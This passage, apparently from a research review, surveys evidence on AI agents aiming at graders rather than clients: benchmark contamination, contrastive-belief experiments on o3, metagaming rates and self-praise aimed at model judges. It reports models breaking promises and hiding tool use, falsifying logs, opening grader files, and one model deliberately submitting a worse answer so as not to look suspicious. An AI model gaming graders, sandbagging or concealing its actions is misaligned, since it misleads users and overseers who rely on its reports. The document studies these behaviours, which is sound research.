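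In a replication in the same paper, the researchers used a newer version of Terminal-Bench and found apparent hidden rules in the newer model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. For a task to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions gave none.

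Some of these cases may be good guesses, because an agent might know suitable vocal ranges from music textbooks and a model judge did the counting. The edited tasks are stronger evidence, because an agent inferring the rules from the task should have changed its behaviour when the task changed.

Benchmark material can also enter a model earlier, during the initial training on huge collections of text. In the same paper, researchers let four models keep writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, together with their reference solutions. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, the model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. The researchers didn't look for rubrics, but a published rubric could leak the same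 way.

A model can gain an advantage from training on similar rubrics even when the exact test questions are kept out of its training data. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) built training material from HealthBench's public rubrics, leaving out the Hard subset, which it used for testing. It checked for copied questions and noted that the rubrics share templates. It therefore interprets its results as success on new questions within a familiar style of rubric, which doesn't show how the model would do with a different style. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) explains that the usual checks miss this kind of advantage because they search for overlapping text, not for familiar patterns in new questions.

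### Understanding the client or covering likely items

Guessing what a client wants is part of doing the job well. A city may not ask about its buses' winter range, but a competent planner in a cold country would cover it anyway. A paragraph on winter range would be useless in a report for Singapore, even if rubrics for bus reports usually reward it.

Benchmark designers can make blind guessing less rewarding by checking that every criterion follows from the request. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes between hidden test cases and hidden requirements. If a request asks for software that reads two file formats, a grader may fairly test it on unseen files in those formats, but not on a third format. Similarly, in a rubric, the planner can keep the correct ten-year cost secret, but a city that wants the report to cover driver training should say so, unless any competent planner would include it. Otherwise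 the points go to agents that happen to add the topic or have seen the rubric.

Unstated requirements get into tests easily. During the development of *BackendForge*, a review agent rejected 113 proposed tests, most often because they were based on an overinterpretation of the task or checked something the written specification did not support.

Changing the request can help show whether an agent understands the task or is following a habit, as it did in the Terminal-Bench audit. The planner could give an agent two versions of the bus task, one for a cold city and one for a tropical city, and compare the reports. If the agent discusses winter range in both, it is probably following a pattern it learned for bus reports. If the tropical report instead covers how air conditioning affects range, the agent has adapted to what the city needs.

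## Whether agents aim at the grader instead of the task

We can tell whether an agent puts the client or the grader first only when serving the client conflicts with scoring well. Clear conflicts are rare, because work that suits the client usually earns high marks too. One would arise if a city asked for a bus report of at most five pages and the agent expected the grader to reward full coverage. The agent would then have to choose between keeping to five pages and writing twenty to score higher.

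Researchers use the term *reward-seeking* for behaviour that depends on what a model expects its grader to reward. This differs from reward hacking, which can come from a fixed habit, such as marking every difficult test to be skipped, without any reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave impeccably as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

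Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, deliberately created such conflicts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain that they did not simply tell a model in the prompt what its grader rewards because the model may distrust the claim. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also shows GPT-5.5 recognizing a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and siding with the users.

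The researchers therefore gave the model the information through training. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and meeting transcripts that treat an invented fact as true, then trained the model under study on them. The documents describe what different parties prefer but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model under study might then just copy what it had read.

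A single invented fact would be ambiguous. In the programming language Python, for example, single and double quotation marks do the same job. If a model learns that the grader prefers double ones and starts to use them, it may be after the marks, or it may assume that users like them too. So the researchers train two copies on opposite facts:

| | The grader prefers | Users prefer |
|---|---|---|
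| Copy A | double quotation marks | single quotation marks |
| Copy B | single quotation marks | double quotation marks |

The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = A's share of programs with double marks − B's share

If A uses double marks in 70% of its programs and B in 40% (invented numbers), the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative for a model that follows the users and near zero for one that ignores both. A habit that already occurs 95% of the time can rise by only 5 points, so the main results use log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), in place of each share *p*.

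Højmark and colleagues used three such coding style choices. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law, which served as a control, and set these other parties against one another. They trained 36 copies of each model version, one for each combination of the three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions.

### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

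The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. The versions were saved at different points of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In every pairing that included the grader, the average gap grew between the earliest and the latest version, and the estimated probability that it truly grew rounds to 100%. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

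The growth was clear on short Python exercises and on one agent task, but smaller on two other sets, where some pairings showed no clear increase.

Using the wrong quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The agent must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completion by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

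| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. It was also small for the early version and large for the late version in a second test, in which the agent suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

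The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the leadership in the same documents preferred completion. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length.

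In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail unfinished work. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and did not tell the user.

### What taught beliefs can and cannot show

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python exercises, the largest gaps pointed to the right party each time. But on the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. They may well be right, but the method is still least certain when comparing user and grader, the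 comparison that matters most to a client.

A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That training raised the average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5 had. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have given them a broader tendency to aim at graders.

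The experiment measures how a model acts on a belief someone gave it. It cannot show which beliefs about graders the model forms on its own, or how often those beliefs affect ordinary work. It also cannot distinguish a model that values high marks for their own sake from one that wants them for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

Memory also complicates the results, because a model that recalls only one side's preference will follow it without weighing the other. In one transcript, the late version of o3 remembered which quotation marks the grader preferred but not which ones the leadership preferred. The researchers examined several other explanations for the trend, including better learning of the documents and longer reasoning, and none accounted for it. They also had to adjust their training recipe many times before it worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean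 either that the model does little reward-seeking or that the training failed.

The trend comes from one training run of an old model without safety training, mostly on short programming tasks. It is weak evidence of how the released o3 behaves, let alone a current model. The grader in the documents is an automatic code grader, and the experiment uses no rubric. For rubric-graded reports, the result shows only that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to graders, and that the effect can extend from style to honesty.

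### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation describes a population in which each member leaves copies in proportion to its success. Applied to training, where successful attempts become more common, it gives

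change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose an agent thinks about the grader in 40% of its bus reports. Those reports score 0.7 on average and the others 0.5, so the overall average is 0.58. The covariance between thinking about the grader and the score is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.048. Dividing by 0.58 gives 0.083, so one round raises the share of reports in which the agent thinks about the grader from 40% to about 48%.

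Training can reinforce a trait that the reward doesn't measure if the trait tends to accompany something that is rewarded. For example, an agent might think about the grader mainly when it is working carefully, and earn its marks for the careful work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this effect with a small artificial policy, a table of actions and their probabilities. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but a trait that tended to accompany this quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany its absence became less common. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however useful it might have been.

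Task variety matters because a specific trick is practiced only on its own kind of task, while a general strategy is practiced on every kind. In an invented example, developers can run 200 training steps, and each step multiplies the odds of any habit that helps on that step's task by 1.02. A trick for one kind of task starts at odds of 1 to 10, while reward-seeking, the general strategy, starts at only 1 to 100.

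| | 2 kinds of task | 20 kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on each kind | 100 | 10 |
| Final odds of the specific trick | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Final odds of reward-seeking | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With two kinds of task, the trick stays ahead of reward-seeking, but with twenty, no trick is practiced enough and reward-seeking overtakes them all on the same budget. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which more task variety can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

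The example assumes that seeking reward helps equally in every kind of task. It also leaves out that reading the client's request carefully helps in every task too, so variety would favour careful reading just as much. More varied tasks should weaken narrow tricks, but they favour reward-seeking over honest effort only where the grader rewards something the client doesn't want.

Rubrics matter here because they let developers train on many kinds of work that no program can check. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose technical reports suggest rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. When every prompt has different hidden criteria, asking what a grader would look for is a strategy that transfers well between prompts. This extension of the argument to rubrics is plausible, but it is only inferred from toy models.

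### Text addressed to the judge

The most direct observation from rubric training is of models praising their own work. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A model judge checked each answer against a rubric and rewarded it only if it met every criterion. In early experiments, Maverick began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. These sentences are useless to the reader, but the judge sometimes accepted them as evidence.

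He et al. responded by training the judge on experts' marks, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1), and by adding two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean answer without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other required the last sentence to be complete. They report that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. When they removed the criteria, the self-praise and overlong answers came back.

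The remedy worked because the fault was easy to describe once someone noticed it. However, the comparison is based on reading examples, and the study gives no figure for how often the model praised itself. A model could also learn subtler assurances that don't look like self-evaluation. The bus report might say "we checked every figure against the city's records", which a client would welcome if it were true.

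Shan and Shao describe the same type of behaviour, repeating the rubric's keywords, and give the example "I have ensured safety". They take this category from the literature and do not measure how common the behaviour is.

All of this could happen without the model thinking about its grader. If answers that happen to include self-praise score higher, training will make self-praise more common, as the Price equation describes. The contrastive method could test whether a model praises itself out of habit or to win marks. A model that does it to win marks should stop once it learns that graders punish self-praise, whereas a habit would persist. He and colleagues did not run such a test, and their added criteria can't settle the question, because training against self-praise would remove it in either case.

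Newer models show signs of similar touches. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that awareness of grading affected how the model presented its coding work, but not the code itself. The effects included hedging, displays of openness and remarks such as "as you asked". Such remarks would not change the results of a program that runs tests, but they might influence a model judge reading the answer. The summary doesn't identify which kind of grader encouraged them.

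### How often models reason about graders

Beyond rubrics, most published figures come from models' written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same o3 training run. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, whether or not the model's guesses are right. A language model read the reasoning and flagged passages that contained metagaming.

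Metagaming increased during training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. Remarks that the task looks like an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. In the test about falsified logs, metagaming became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

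The next table compares the end of this training phase with the released o3, which had gone through safety training as well.

| Test | Metagaming, late in the run | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late in the run → released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | not reported |
| Questions on which a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
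| Logs that the agent is under pressure to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Safety training evidently had no uniform effect on this kind of reasoning. The sharp drop in the last row could mean that the model learned to be honest for better reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Such reasoning is far rarer in ordinary use than in the tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. They caution against comparing these two rates, which come from different models. If the monitor missed cases, both rates are too low, but it would have to miss nearly all cases for the true rates to match those in the tests, which the researchers designed to put the model in a dilemma.

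Agents' actions provide a second kind of evidence. In tests built to expose reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of these actions came without any written mention of a grader. In up to a third of samples, the models searched for or opened the grader's files.

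The paper also collects cases involving newer models. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. These cases involve answer keys and programmed tests, where the right file reveals almost everything. An agent graded with a rubric has less to extract, unless it can access the file containing the criteria.

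A third approach monitors the model's internal activity. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, this kind of monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading. For Fable 5, Digital Applied puts the rate at about 24% in coding environments that were especially open to cheating and about 3% in real use. In 6% of the episodes in those coding environments, the model was actively trying to exploit the grader.

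These percentages measure different things in different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. They suggest that awareness of graders is common when the task resembles a test and uncommon otherwise, and that written reasoning reveals only part of that awareness.

### Other explanations

An agent may think about a grader to interpret an unclear request. If it wonders whether hidden tests will check a special case, it may just be working out what the software should do, much as a human contractor would ask what the client is likely to inspect. Counting every such remark as evidence that the agent is aiming at the grader instead of the task therefore overstates the problem.

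Cases where the request is clear are more telling. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. This is hard to explain as an interpretation of the user's instruction, although the model might have mistaken the data block for an instruction from the developer. The contrastive experiment is stronger evidence because its documents explicitly state that the users or developers want the opposite.

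A model's written reasoning may also not show what caused its behaviour. One test in the metagaming study was a survey about the powers the model would like to have. In that test, o3 considered a growing range of things that might earn reward, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started. The model may have written this reasoning alongside a decision it would have made anyway. There is better evidence that information about the grader affects Fable 5's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Information about the grader was evidently helping the model to score, though this alone doesn't show that the model was working against users.

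The hardest problem in telling whether an agent aims at the grader is that good work usually earns high marks. In one transcript, a model did exactly what the users wanted because it expected graders to reward that, and no ordinary test would have revealed the motive. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare across o3's training environments in the period that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, so aiming at the grader and aiming at the task rarely called for different behavior during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other, similar motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward and carry different risks.

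An agent aiming at the grader and an agent aiming at the task would act differently on whatever the rubric leaves out. An agent trying to serve the city would check whether the depot's power supply can charge the fleet, while one trying to score well might guess that no criterion covers the power supply and work on a summary page instead. But a careless agent would also skip the check, so the omission doesn't show that an agent was aiming at the grader.

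Researchers could test whether an agent aims at the grader by teaching one copy that graders of consultancy reports reward a long section on risks while clients prefer a short one, and teaching another copy the reverse. If both copies wrote the section at the length they were taught graders prefer, the agent would be putting the grader's preferences ahead of the client's.
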